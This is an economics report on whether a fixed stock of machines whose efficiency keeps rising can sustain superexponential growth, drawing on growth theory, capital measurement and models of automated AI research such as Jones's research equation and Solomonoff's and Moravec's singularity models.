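# Whether fixed physical capital with rising efficiency can sustain superexponential growth

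## What the question means and the terms it needs

An economy can grow by adding machines or by getting more out of the machines it already has. Growth is superexponential when its percentage rate keeps rising, for example from 5% this year to 6% next year and 8% the year after. One way to get such growth is for machines to build more machines. This report asks whether growth can keep accelerating when the stock of machines stays fixed and only their efficiency, the useful output per machine, improves. The question matters for forecasts about artificial intelligence because AI systems have begun to do some of the research that makes computing more efficient, and better software can arrive much sooner than new chip factories.

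Suppose a data centre houses 10,000 chips and will never house more. Staff replace a chip only when it wears out. Programmers keep finding ways to do the same job with fewer operations, so the work done per chip keeps rising. If the programmers are AI systems running on those chips, each efficiency gain gives the centre more research labour to look for the next one. Progress might speed up without end, or it might slow as the easy improvements run out.

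Parts of this arrangement already exist. In early 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set up code that trained a small language model to a fixed standard in the equivalent of 45 minutes on eight H100 chips. Other programmers competed to cut the time on the same hardware. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, they reached 3 minutes by January 2025, stayed near that mark until July, and then got down to 2 minutes 20 seconds. Training became nineteen times faster with no extra chips, but most of the gain came early, so efficiency rose greatly without accelerating. AI systems can now do this kind of work too. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that proposes an idea, implements it, runs an experiment, checks the result and chooses the next experiment. The system set records on three benchmarks, one of which measures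 how fast small models can be trained.

### What "fixed" can mean

For the data centre, fixed physical capital means a stock of machines that stays constant, with one replacement for each machine that wears out. Accountants use "fixed" differently. *Private Fixed Investment* (2019), a handbook chapter from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, defines fixed assets as produced assets used in production for more than a year, and the stock of them can grow. The data-centre definition still needs a measure by which the stock is constant.

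Suppose that all 10,000 chips wear out and the centre buys 10,000 of a newer model. The new chip has the same constant-price cost, meaning its cost after removing general inflation, but it does twice the work and draws 40% more power. Capital has not changed if we measure it by number of machines or constant-price cost, but it has risen 40% if we measure it by power. If electricity supply is the limit, the centre can run only about 7,100 of the new chips, and its total work rises 43% instead of doubling.

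Power is a realistic limit. Operators typically plan a site for all chips reaching peak power at once, according to a September 2026 item on NVIDIA's *GB300 NVL72* developer page.

National accounts, the statistics behind GDP, measure capital in yet another way. Statisticians split every change in spending into a change in price and a change in "volume", which includes quality. The rule in *Measuring prices, volumes and productivity*, a draft chapter of the United Nations' international accounting standard, is to treat different qualities of a product exactly like different products. Under that rule, the new chip's quality-adjusted price has halved, because the same money buys twice the work. The centre's capital has therefore doubled, and its efficiency per unit of capital has not changed. The physical facts are the same as in the description where capital stayed fixed and efficiency doubled.

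In *After "Technical Progress and the Aggregate Production Function"*, the economist Robert Solow (2001) made the same point with two imaginary economies. In the first, machines never change but take less and less labour to build. In the second, machines always take the same labour to build but work better each year, and the statistician measures output by "counting the number of legs and dividing by four". Someone who sees only economy-wide totals and price indices cannot tell the two economies apart.

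The amount of capital recorded in official figures therefore depends on how well price statisticians track quality. The US price index for computers, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes as FRED's *Final sales of computers (chain-type price index)* (2025), was 100 in 2017 and 100.09 in 2024. So a dollar spent on computers in 2024 counted as almost the same amount of computer equipment as a dollar spent in 2017. According to the United Nations chapter, an index that misses some of the improvement in computers overstates price rises and understates volumes. Measured capital then excludes the missed improvement, and an economist studying the figures may attribute it to efficiency.

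"Fixed capital with rising efficiency" has a clear meaning only if capital is measured without adjusting for quality, for example by the number of machines, their cost at constant prices or their power use. The choice among these three still matters. Replacing a chip with one that draws 40% more power leaves the count unchanged but increases capital measured by power use.

### Embodied and disembodied change

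A better algorithm and a faster chip can both double the work that a data centre does, but the algorithm runs on chips already in the racks, while the faster chip must first be bought and installed. Economists call the algorithm disembodied technical change and the chip embodied technical change. According to Hercowitz (1997), in *The "Embodiment" Controversy*, disembodied change affects output growth independently of capital accumulation, while embodied change has no effect without investment. Solow's example of embodied change was the jet engine, which could not raise productivity unless airlines bought jets. In a 1960 passage that Greenwood and Jovanovic (2001) quote in *Accounting for Growth*, he compared disembodied change to a time-and-motion study, which reorganises work without changing the equipment.

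One-for-one replacement can bring embodied change into a fixed stock, but slowly. If chips last five years and wear out evenly, a new model that is twice as good raises the centre's average efficiency by 20% in its first year and doubles it only after five years. A better algorithm can double efficiency at once. Embodied change also depends on factories outside the centre, whose own capital may have to grow to produce the better chip. Some cases fall in between. Solow noted that firms can sometimes retrofit new technology to old equipment at small expense.

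Headline figures often mix the two kinds. In January 2026 Karpathy, in a note that Willison (2026) reproduced, compared the cost of training GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with the cost of matching its score on a set of tests seven years later. The cost had fallen about 600-fold, from about $43,000 to about $73. The original run used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, or 5,376 chip-hours, at $8 each. The new run used eight H100s for 3.04 hours, or about 24 chip-hours, at $3 each. That is about 220 times fewer chip-hours, but part of the reduction came from the H100 being a much faster chip than the TPU v3. Only the part that would remain on the 2019 chips is disembodied, and it can't be calculated from the cost figures alone.

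### Kinds of growth

Doubling times are a convenient way to compare growth paths. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. Under linear growth, where the same amount is added each year, every doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The table gives the years each path takes to complete a number of doublings, assuming the first takes one year.

| Doublings completed | Size (start = 1) | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter | Each doubling 10% longer |
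|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 32 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10.0 | 6.5 | 15.9 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 20.0 | 8.8 | 57.3 |
| 50 | about 1 quadrillion | 50.0 | 9.9 | 1,164 |

The three paths look alike for the first few doublings, so they are hard to tell apart from a short run of data. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, growth continues forever but falls further and further behind an exponential. If each takes 10% less time, the infinite series of doubling times (1 year, 0.9, 0.81 and so on) adds up to 10 years, so the quantity passes every finite level before year 10. Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date is called singular growth.

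Superexponential growth does not always lead to a singularity. If successive doublings take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they also get shorter without limit, but the total time they take is infinite, so the quantity is finite at every date. The philosopher Toby Ord stresses this distinction in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), with the example of a quantity that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continued, the quantity would eventually outgrow every exponential but never reach a vertical asymptote. Rising growth rates alone therefore do not indicate a singularity. Ord also doubts that anyone in the field expects a quantity to become infinite when a model has a singularity. He interprets the singularity's date as a point before which the model must stop fitting.

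### The research equation

To ask which path the data centre would follow, economists need a rule for how research turns into progress. Most of the work on this question starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, here the efficiency of the machines, and dA/dt is its rate of increase. For AI, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines A as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a system to a given level of ability, so A doubles when reaching that level takes half as much computing power.

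L is the amount of research labour at work and δ is a constant that sets the productivity of each researcher.

The exponent λ, the duplication parameter, determines how much faster research progresses when more researchers work at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ = 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ = 0.5, because researchers duplicate one another's work or get in each other's way. Ord calls this the stepping-on-toes effect.

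The exponent β, the idea-difficulty parameter, captures how past progress slows further progress, which Ord calls the fishing-out effect. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β). If the number of researchers is constant, growth is exponential when β = 0, because the rate never changes, and linear when β = 1, because the rate halves each time A doubles. Research cited by Cunningham and colleagues points to a positive β in ordinary industries, since steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. The increase in effort needed depends on both exponents. If β = 1 and λ = 0.5, each doubling of A requires four times as many researchers to keep the percentage growth rate constant.

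In the data centre the researchers are programs, so L is no longer a number of people. Ord writes it as L = CA, where C is the physical computing power devoted to research. This product is often called effective compute. With C fixed, L rises only when A does, so efficiency feeds back into its own growth. The feedback through λ speeds up growth, while β slows it. Economists summarise the balance as the returns to research, r = λ/β, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. In the simplest model, growth accelerates when r exceeds 1.

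### When one input runs short

The research equation has only one kind of input. Real research and production combine several, and much depends on how easily one can replace another. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures this. If ovens become 1% cheaper relative to cooks, σ is the percentage by which a restaurant owner raises the ratio of ovens to cooks. A low σ means that an extra oven is a poor replacement for a missing cook.

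A standard formula for the number of meals Y, with X ovens and Z cooks of equal initial importance, is

Y = [½ X^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ Z^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Suppose the restaurant starts with X and Z both at 1, then multiplies its ovens by 100 while the number of cooks stays the same. If σ is 2, it serves about 30 times as many meals. As σ approaches 1, the increase approaches 10 times. If σ is 0.5, output almost doubles, but adding more ovens can never take it past double because the cooks limit it. Whenever σ is below 1, the scarcer input caps output in this way. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put today's elasticity between capital and labour at no more than 1.

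The same arithmetic applies inside the data centre. AI researchers may need computing power to run experiments as well as to think. If good ideas are a poor substitute for experiments, a fixed number of chips could hold research back however clever the programs become.

### Two claims to keep apart

Even if efficiency can accelerate on a fixed stock of machines, total economic output may not. Machines that do research raise their own efficiency, A, but machines that only produce goods have an efficiency, B, that somebody else must improve. The output of these goods-producing machines also depends on labour, land, energy and other inputs.

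Cunningham and colleagues use separate equations for algorithmic efficiency, AI capabilities and economic output. In their model, efficiency can accelerate while capabilities do not, for instance if capabilities hit a hard ceiling. Even if capabilities do accelerate, they may be narrow, useful for finding better algorithms but of little use in the wider economy. Ord likewise distinguishes an "efficiency explosion", in which A rises explosively, from an intelligence explosion.

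Trammell and Korinek find a similar divide when they compare automating production with automating research. Machines that can do all the work in production, including building more machines, would raise economic growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions. Automating research alone has less certain effects. A fixed stock of machines rules out the first route by definition, so growth has to come from rising efficiency. If labour and other inputs also stay constant, and production has constant returns to scale, output can never grow faster than the efficiency of the machines.

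Total output may grow far more slowly than computing efficiency. Suppose that computing accounts for 5% of the value of production and that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between computing and everything else is 0.5. Doubling computing efficiency then raises total output by 2.6%, and a tenfold increase raises it by 4.7%. Even if efficiency went to infinity at a finite date, output would rise by only 5.3%.

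## Growth theory: better machines in an economy with workers

Most machines make goods and do no research. A loom weaves cloth, and its efficiency, B, rises only when people elsewhere invent something. Economists write the output of an economy with such machines as

Y = F(BK, L)

where K is the stock of machines and L is the number of workers. F has constant returns to scale, so doubling both machines and workers doubles output. The product BK is effective capital: 100 machines with B = 2 do the work of 200 machines with B = 1. In most growth models K rises along with output. Here K stays constant, and B rises for reasons outside the model.

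### Machines of different ages

Firms own machines of many ages, and a single number B has to stand for all of them. In 1960 Solow showed when this is legitimate. In his model a machine keeps the quality of the year it came from, its vintage, and newer vintages are better. The machines of vintage v produce

Y_v = (q_v K_v)^α L_v^(1−α)

where q_v is their quality, K_v is the number still in use, L_v is the number of workers operating them, and α is the weight of capital in production. Workers move between vintages until one more worker would add the same output on any of them. At that point every vintage has the same ratio of effective capital to workers, and the vintages add up exactly:

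Y = J^α L^(1−α), where J is the sum of q_v K_v over all vintages

A firm with 100 old machines and 100 new ones that are three times as good has J = 400. It produces as much as it would with 400 old machines, and it assigns three quarters of its workers to the new ones. Since J = BK, B is the average quality of the machines in use.

The model also shows how fast embodied progress reaches a fixed stock. Suppose firms replace a fraction δ of their machines each year and the quality of new machines grows at a constant rate g. The average machine then settles at δ/(δ + g) of the quality of the newest, so it lags behind but improves at the same rate. If δ and g are both 20% a year, the average machine is half as good as the newest, and both improve by 20% a year.

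When progress accelerates, the average quality of the machine stock falls further behind that of new machines. In an extreme case, this lag can remove a singularity. If the quality of new machines goes to infinity in proportion to 1/√(time remaining), the average quality of the stock is still finite on the final date, because firms replace too few machines in the last moments.

### Better machines or more machines

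Economists cannot tell from economy-wide totals alone whether machines improved or multiplied, as Solow's two imaginary economies illustrate. Jorgenson (1966), in *The Embodiment Hypothesis*, had already raised this objection to Solow's 1960 model. An economist free to choose the price index for machines can explain the same totals with either embodied or disembodied progress. To separate the two, the economist needs evidence about machine quality from outside the totals.

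Hulten (1992), in *Growth Accounting When Technical Change Is Embodied in Capital*, took such evidence from equipment-price studies that had estimated quality change and asked how much of the growth in total factor productivity (TFP) came from better equipment. TFP growth is the output growth left after subtracting the contributions of measured capital and labour, so it includes any improvement in machines not counted in measured capital.

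For US manufacturing between 1949 and 1983, Hulten attributed as much as 20% of TFP growth to embodied progress. He also estimated that the best available equipment was as much as 23% more efficient than the average. Under the replacement formula above, a 23% gap is consistent with firms replacing 10% of their machines a year and new machines improving by 2.3% a year. So economists can distinguish embodied progress from more capital, but only as reliably as the price studies measure quality.

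### What equipment prices show

Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell (1997), in *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change*, arrived at a much larger role for better equipment. In a simplified version of their model, an economy divides its output between consumption, c, and investment, i:

c + i = z f(k, l)

Here k is effective capital, l is labour, and z is "neutral" progress, which raises output from any mix of inputs. Spending i on machines adds q × i to effective capital, before wear. A rise in q, called investment-specific technical change, means that the same spending buys more or better machines.

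The economists measured q as the price of consumption goods divided by the quality-adjusted price of equipment. If a computer of given power costs half as much next year while food and clothing cost the same, q for computers doubles. By this measure, investment-specific change accounted for most of postwar US growth.

According to Oulton's *Investment-specific technological change and growth accounting* (2004), that is about twice the share that conventional growth accounting gives. Oulton attributed most of the difference to Greenwood and colleagues' use of an equipment price index that fell much faster than the official one. The same problem is worse with chip price indexes.

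The rest of the difference arises because the two methods measure different things. Suppose capital's weight in production is 1/3, investment is 20% of output, and q grows by 3% a year. Conventional accounting multiplies the growth of q by investment's share of output, which gives 0.6 percentage points of productivity growth. Greenwood and colleagues calculate how fast the economy would grow in the long run if q were the only source of progress. In this example, it would grow by 1.5% a year, because better machines raise output and part of the extra output goes into still more machines.

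With fixed capital, the second step does not occur. If firms spend the same amount on machines every year, at constant prices, effective capital grows at 3% and output at only 1%. A third of the growth in the long-run calculation therefore comes from rising spending on machines.

Oulton also pointed out that the ratio q measures faster progress in making equipment only if equipment makers and other firms combine capital and labour in the same way. For example, if equipment makers use more capital per worker than other firms and wages rise relative to the cost of capital, equipment becomes relatively cheaper even when productivity grows equally fast in both sectors.

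### Three cases with a fixed stock

How much a rising B does for output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between effective capital and labour. Give capital a weight of 1/3 and labour a weight of 2/3, and the formula from the restaurant example becomes

Y = [⅓ (BK)^((σ−1)/σ) + ⅔ L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

B, K and L all start at 1, and K and L stay fixed. The table shows output as B rises. The figures in brackets are the annual growth rate of output at that point if B grows by 10% a year.

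| Efficiency, B | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 (3.3%) | 1.00 (3.3%) | 1.00 (3.3%) |
| 2 | 1.20 (2.0%) | 1.26 (3.3%) | 1.30 (4.1%) |
| 10 | 1.43 (0.5%) | 2.15 (3.3%) | 2.96 (6.1%) |
| 100 | 1.49 (0.05%) | 4.64 (3.3%) | 16.0 (8.3%) |
| 1,000 | 1.50 (0.005%) | 10.0 (3.3%) | 126 (9.4%) |
| Infinite | 1.50 (0%) | No limit (3.3%) | No limit (10%) |

With σ = 0.5, the formula simplifies to Y = 3B/(1 + 2B). The first doubling of B raises output by 20%, but all later improvements together add at most another 25%. However efficient the machines become, output cannot rise more than 50% above its starting level, because the workers' part of production has not changed.

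When σ = 1, output equals the cube root of B, so each doubling of B raises output by 26%, whether B starts at 1 or 1 million. If B grows at a steady rate, output grows at a third of that rate.

With σ = 2, output growth rises from 3.3% a year towards 10%, although B never grows faster than 10%. The growth rate rises slowly, by ever smaller steps, and never passes 10%. When B reaches 100, after 46 years, output is growing at 8.3% a year.

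In each case, output grows at the growth rate of B multiplied by capital's share of income. That share falls when σ is below 1, because the machines' services lose value as they become plentiful. It rises when σ is above 1, but it cannot exceed 100%. Lasting superexponential growth, in which the growth rate of output rises without limit, therefore requires the growth rate of B to rise without limit too. When σ is 1 or more, this is also sufficient, because output always grows at least a third as fast as B. When σ is below 1, output cannot exceed its ceiling, however fast B grows.

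Most evidence puts σ below 1. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites a survey of published estimates that supports a mean of 0.3, and two recent studies with values from 0.4 to 0.7. It also reports that the share of US private business income going to information technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, although computing power kept growing enormously. An elasticity below 1 would produce such a fall.

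These estimates are for economies where machines could do only part of the work. If machines take over the workers' tasks, the ceiling of 1.5 no longer holds.

### Uzawa's theorem

An elasticity below 1 makes past growth hard to explain, because large improvements in machines should then have shrunk capital's share of income towards zero. Jones and Tonetti report that in US private business, capital's share was 35% in 1950, 33% in both 1975 and 2000, and 42% in 2023.

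In 1961 the economist Hirofumi Uzawa proved a theorem that makes the problem precise. It applies to an economy with constant returns to scale in which people either consume output or turn it into capital. If output, capital and consumption all grow at constant rates from some date on, then capital must grow as fast as output, and it must be possible to write production as Y = F(K, AL), where progress raises only A, the effectiveness of labour.

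To prove this, suppose output and capital both double over some period while the number of workers stays the same. With the original technology and constant returns, doubling capital would double output only if labour doubled too. Progress must therefore have had the same effect as doubling the number of workers, so the growth in output requires no rise in B.

Steady growth with B rising forever is therefore impossible in such an economy unless σ = 1, when a rise in B is equivalent to a rise in A. With capital's weight at 1/3, doubling B then has the same effect as making every worker 41% more effective.

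The theorem describes only economies that already grow at constant rates, so it doesn't rule out acceleration. It also doesn't restrict an economy with a fixed stock of machines, because its conditions require capital to grow along with output. It does explain why growth models usually put progress in A, even though much of the visible progress of the last two centuries has been in machines.

### Machines that take over tasks

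Jones and Liu (2022), in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, put all technological progress in machines and still obtained steady growth. In their model, machines can get better at tasks they already do, as when a faster lathe replaces a slower one, or take over tasks from workers. When σ is below 1, improvement at existing tasks lowers capital's share of income, while automation raises it. Growth is steady when these two effects balance.

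A small example shows why automation makes such a difference, and it works with a fixed number of machines. Suppose output requires many equally important tasks, with an elasticity of 0.5 between them. Machines do a fraction b of the tasks and workers do the rest. Set the number of machines, the number of workers and the productivity of each worker at 1, and let m be the efficiency of a machine at any task it does. Output is

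Y = 1 / [b²/m + (1 − b)²]

If machines with m = 1 do half the tasks, output is 2. If the same number of machines and workers remain but the machines become 100 times as efficient, output rises to 3.96, close to the ceiling of 4, as long as the machines still do only half the tasks. If they expand to 90% of the tasks, output rises to 55, about 28 times its original level.

Fitting Y = F(BK, AL) to the second case would show that A had risen 25-fold, although no worker had become better at any task. A rises because workers are now concentrated in the 10% of tasks that machines cannot do, so those tasks get far more labour than before. B would have risen only 31-fold, because the same machines are now spread over more tasks. Progress that happens entirely in machines can therefore look labour-augmenting, as Uzawa's theorem requires.

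Jones and Liu use the same framework to explain why computing has had a limited macroeconomic effect. Very fast progress on the tasks that computers already do makes those tasks cheap, and their share of the economy shrinks. Computers' share of income is now 3%, so a 10% improvement in computers raises output by about 0.3%. Computing has a large effect on growth only if computers also keep taking on new tasks.

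### How much past growth depended on automation

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure this for US private business from 1950 to 2023. They start from TFP growth of 1.2% a year. With output written as F(BK, AL), that growth combines a 2.3% annual rise in A with a 1.0% annual fall in B. Measured B fell even though machines did not get worse, because automation spreads capital over more tasks and official capital figures already include some of the improvement in machines as more capital.

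To find what was driving A and B, Jones and Tonetti needed to know the share of tasks machines did in each decade. They asked OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, to list the tasks essential to each sector and judge which of them machines had taken over, and by when. For private business, the estimated share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. They also assumed that the tasks next in line for automation use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. On these assumptions, with σ at 0.3, machines' efficiency at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers' efficiency at theirs.

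They next considered a case in which machines kept improving at the historical rate but took over no new tasks after 1950. Capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing by 2023, instead of reaching 42%, and TFP growth would have been 87% lower. On these figures, better machines doing the same tasks would have given the United States very little growth.

Freezing the tasks in 1987 would have removed 57% of TFP growth in motor vehicles and 50% in retail, but only 20% in computer manufacturing. These figures are lower than the 87% partly because the later starting date leaves less time for losses to build up.

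The 87% is a lower bound given the assumptions, but it depends heavily on them. It drops to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5, the value that Jones and Tonetti used in January 2026. (A loss above 100% means that the calculation makes all other sources of growth negative.) *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a seminar they gave that February, puts automation's contribution at "around half". The weakest input is the AI tool's list. If the list overstates the pace of automation by a factor of two, machines' lead over workers in private business shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and most of the result disappears.

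The exercise bears only indirectly on fixed capital, because it freezes the list of jobs but lets the number of machines grow as it did in history. A constant stock of machines can support a large rise in output if improvements let the machines do new kinds of work, but a much smaller one if improvements only make them faster at the old kinds.

### When machines can do almost everything

Long-run growth depends on whether the last few tasks still need people. Jones and Tonetti show that if 5% of tasks always do, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which they assume is 0.5% a year. If machines take over every task, production becomes Y = BK and growth explodes, but only if machines also build more machines. With K constant, output grows exactly as fast as B.

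In an intermediate case, the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Jones and Tonetti simulate this case with research funded from the economy's output, so the rise in B now comes from within the model. If machines improve relative to workers as they did in private business as a whole, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If all machines improve as they did in computer manufacturing, growth passes 6% by 2030 and income becomes infinite before 2060.

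The difference depends on a number called Φ, which measures how much further output a 1% rise in output eventually generates by funding research. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. Φ is 0.95 in one simulation and 2.06 in the other.

Φ includes a multiplier of 1/(1 − s), where s is capital's share of income, because firms reinvest some output in additional machines. On this path s settles at about 0.36. Keeping the stock of machines constant removes the multiplier and lowers the two values of Φ to about 0.6 and 1.3. The faster economy would still explode, and the slower one would be further from doing so.

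That second result generously assumes that tractors, ovens and all other machines improve the way computers have, though computers are the fastest-improving machines in history. The progress in computers also came from an industry whose factories and research teams were growing.

### Hardware and software as essential inputs

Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, divide the economy differently. They argue that production always needs both physical action and instructions for it. Hardware (X) supplies the action and includes human muscle, machines and computers. Software (S) supplies the instructions and includes human thought and computer programs. A robot can replace a porter and a program can replace a clerk, but robots and porters both need instructions.

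Output is Y = F(X, S), where X is hardware and S is software. The function has constant returns to scale and an elasticity of substitution between hardware and software that they expect to be below 1. Output is zero if either input is missing. As software grows without limit, output per unit of hardware approaches a finite number, a, so total output can never exceed aX. If hardware is fixed, this ceiling is fixed too, and faster progress in software only brings the economy to it sooner.

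Automating every job does not remove this limit. In Jones and Tonetti's model, labour is the scarce input, so output can follow B once machines can do everything, but in Growiec and colleagues' model, full automation leaves hardware as the scarce input. Growiec and colleagues forecast roughly ten times faster growth once AI can fully automate production, but that growth comes from accumulating computers.

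Much of the disagreement is about what counts as hardware. Growiec and colleagues treat a truck that carries twice the load on the same fuel, or a chip that does twice the computations on the same energy, as more hardware, much as national accounts count better machines as more capital. They count only better instructions as technological progress. The ceiling therefore applies to what software can get out of a given amount of physical action, and the output of a fixed number of machines can rise above it as long as engineers can make each machine do more.

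They do not expect engineers to manage that forever, because energy efficiency has physical limits and unbounded progress in hardware would break the laws of thermodynamics. They note that if such progress were possible, it could remove the scarcity of computing power and produce superexponential growth.

Research in their model uses the same two inputs, hardware and software. If they are complements in research, a fixed stock of hardware also limits how many new ideas can appear in a year, no matter how good the software is.

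## Growth theory: a fixed stock of machines that does research

A computer, unlike a loom, can help design a faster computer or write a better program. When machines do the research that improves them, their efficiency, A, no longer depends on outside inventors.

### Doublings that get shorter

Suppose computer speed doubles every two years while people do the research, and then programs take over the research. The first doubling still takes two years. The programs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so computer speed passes every finite level within four years.

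Ord credits this argument to Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI research. The exact series appears in a message by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which the economist Robin Hanson (1996) quoted on a mailing list. Yudkowsky (1998) later said the series illustrated feedback but was not a plausible scenario, partly because nothing justified assuming the doublings would continue forever.

The original essay has a more detailed model. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years while human computer scientists do the research. Adding an equal number of artificial scientists would cut the halving time to two years. His equations are

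dc/dt = R x and d(ln x)/dt = k c

Here c is the size of the research community, human and artificial, and x is the computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1. The constant k makes costs halve every four years when c is 1. R is annual spending on research machines, and R = 1 is enough to buy the equivalent of the whole human research community in a year at the starting price.

For any positive R, the research community becomes infinite at a finite date. With R = 0.1, that happens after about 11 years. Cutting the spending by another factor of ten delays it only to about 21 years.

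This model does not yet hold capital fixed, because each year's purchases add to the machines already in use. If spending stops, the community no longer benefits from cheaper chips, so c stays at 1 and the cost of computing keeps halving every four years without accelerating.

Replacing machines one for one is enough to restore explosive growth. Suppose the whole research community consists of machines, and each year its managers replace a fifth of them with the latest model at the same inflation-adjusted cost. With Solomonoff's numbers, research capacity becomes infinite after about 11 years, or after 5.8 years if the managers could replace every machine as soon as a better one appeared.

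### How much each generation must improve

Solomonoff assumed that a research community of a given size always improves computing at the same percentage rate, so ideas never get harder to find. The roboticist Hans Moravec explored weaker assumptions in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He let W be the world's knowledge and V be computing power. If computers produce all new knowledge, then dW/dt = V.

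When each unit of knowledge (W) multiplies computing power (V) by the same factor, computing power reaches infinity at a finite date. Moravec found that this also happens when knowledge helps much less, for example when V = W². But when V = W, growth is only exponential.

To see why, we can treat each unit of knowledge as a generation of machines. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, the generations take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, … units of time, which add up to infinity. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, all the generations together take only 1.64 times as long as the first, even though there are infinitely many.

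Moravec's *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) located the boundary between these two cases. In Ord's restatement, the speed of the nth generation has to rise faster than n log(n) log(log(n))..., however many nested logarithms are included. A speed of n log(n) is too slow, but n log(n)² is fast enough.

Moravec obtained V = W² by assuming that the speed of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge. If the number of computers is fixed, the same assumption about speed gives V = W, and growth is exponential rather than ending in a singularity.

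He also considered people and computers working side by side, with dW/dt = 1 + V and V = exp(W). At first, people do nearly all the research, and computing power follows Moore's law. Years of steady data would give little warning of the singularity in this model. If computing power doubles every two years in the early period, it is less than 1% above that trend fourteen years before the singularity, about 55% above it three years before, and 3.4 times the trend one year before.

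In the mailing-list thread *Re: Hans Moravec*, the programmer Hal Finney objected that knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to computing power. He expected diminishing returns, and also losses from coordinating ever more computers and people. The exponents β and λ in Jones's research equation measure these two effects.

### The threshold

When programs are the only researchers, L = CA (computing power times efficiency), and the research equation, dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β), becomes

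dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate:

g = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

With C fixed, A is the only thing on the right-hand side that changes. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as A rises. If the two are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, growth slows. So growth is superexponential exactly when r = λ/β exceeds 1. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, which also has its threshold at 1.)

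If the number of human researchers grew by 5% a year, efficiency would eventually grow by r × 5% a year. In the closed loop, a rise in efficiency raises research labour by the same percentage. When r is 1.2, 5% more labour eventually yields 6% more efficiency, and therefore 6% more labour. When r is 0.8, the same 5% yields only 4%, so each gain is smaller than the last and growth slows.

Cunningham and colleagues reach the same threshold by adding up feedback loops. A 1% rise in A changes the rate of improvement, dA/dt, by (1 − β)% directly and by another λ% through the extra research labour. Growth accelerates if the total is more than 1%. They point out that fully automatic research can still slow down, so machines able to design better machines would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion. This contradicts the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that such machines would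 "unquestionably" cause one.

To find the date of the singularity, put everything containing A on one side:

A^(−1−λ+β) dA = δ C^λ dt

Integrating from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives a finite time when λ exceeds β:

t* = 1 / [(λ − β) g₀]

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. Until then, efficiency follows A = A₀ (1 − t/t*)^(−1/(λ−β)).

A larger fixed stock of chips raises g₀ and brings the explosion forward. The waiting time is proportional to C^(−λ), so with λ = 0.6, doubling the number of chips cuts it by about a third, and a tenfold increase cuts it by three quarters. But C does not appear in the condition λ > β, so the number of chips affects when an explosion happens, not whether it happens.

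With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, efficiency growth slows over time if the stock of chips is fixed. Doubling the stock once immediately raises the growth rate by 32%, but the rate falls back to its original level by the time efficiency has risen 16-fold, and it keeps falling. If the stock instead grew by 10% every year, it would sustain efficiency growth of 40% a year.

### Three cases

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table compares three cases in which the first doubling takes one year.

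| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 1, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | 1.2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 6.7% shorter | 29% shorter | 7.2% longer |
| Years until A is 32 times its start | 4.4 | 2.8 | 5.8 |
| Years until A is about 1,000 times | 7.5 | 3.3 | 13.9 |
| Years until A is about 1 million times | 11.2 | 3.41 | 41.8 |
| Years until A is infinite | 14.9 | 3.41 | Never |

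The first case reaches a singularity in finite time, but for years it looks much like exponential growth. A thousandfold rise in efficiency only doubles its growth rate. In the second case, the same rise multiplies the growth rate by 32. The third case never reaches a singularity, but efficiency still improves a thousandfold in 14 years with no added chips.

Whether growth accelerates depends only on r, but how sharply it accelerates depends on λ − β, which equals β(r − 1). If λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, r is 2, as in the second case, but λ − β is only 0.1, so the path is the same as in the first case and ends after 15 years instead of the second case's 3.4. An estimate of r therefore gives the speed of an explosion only when combined with an estimate of β or λ.

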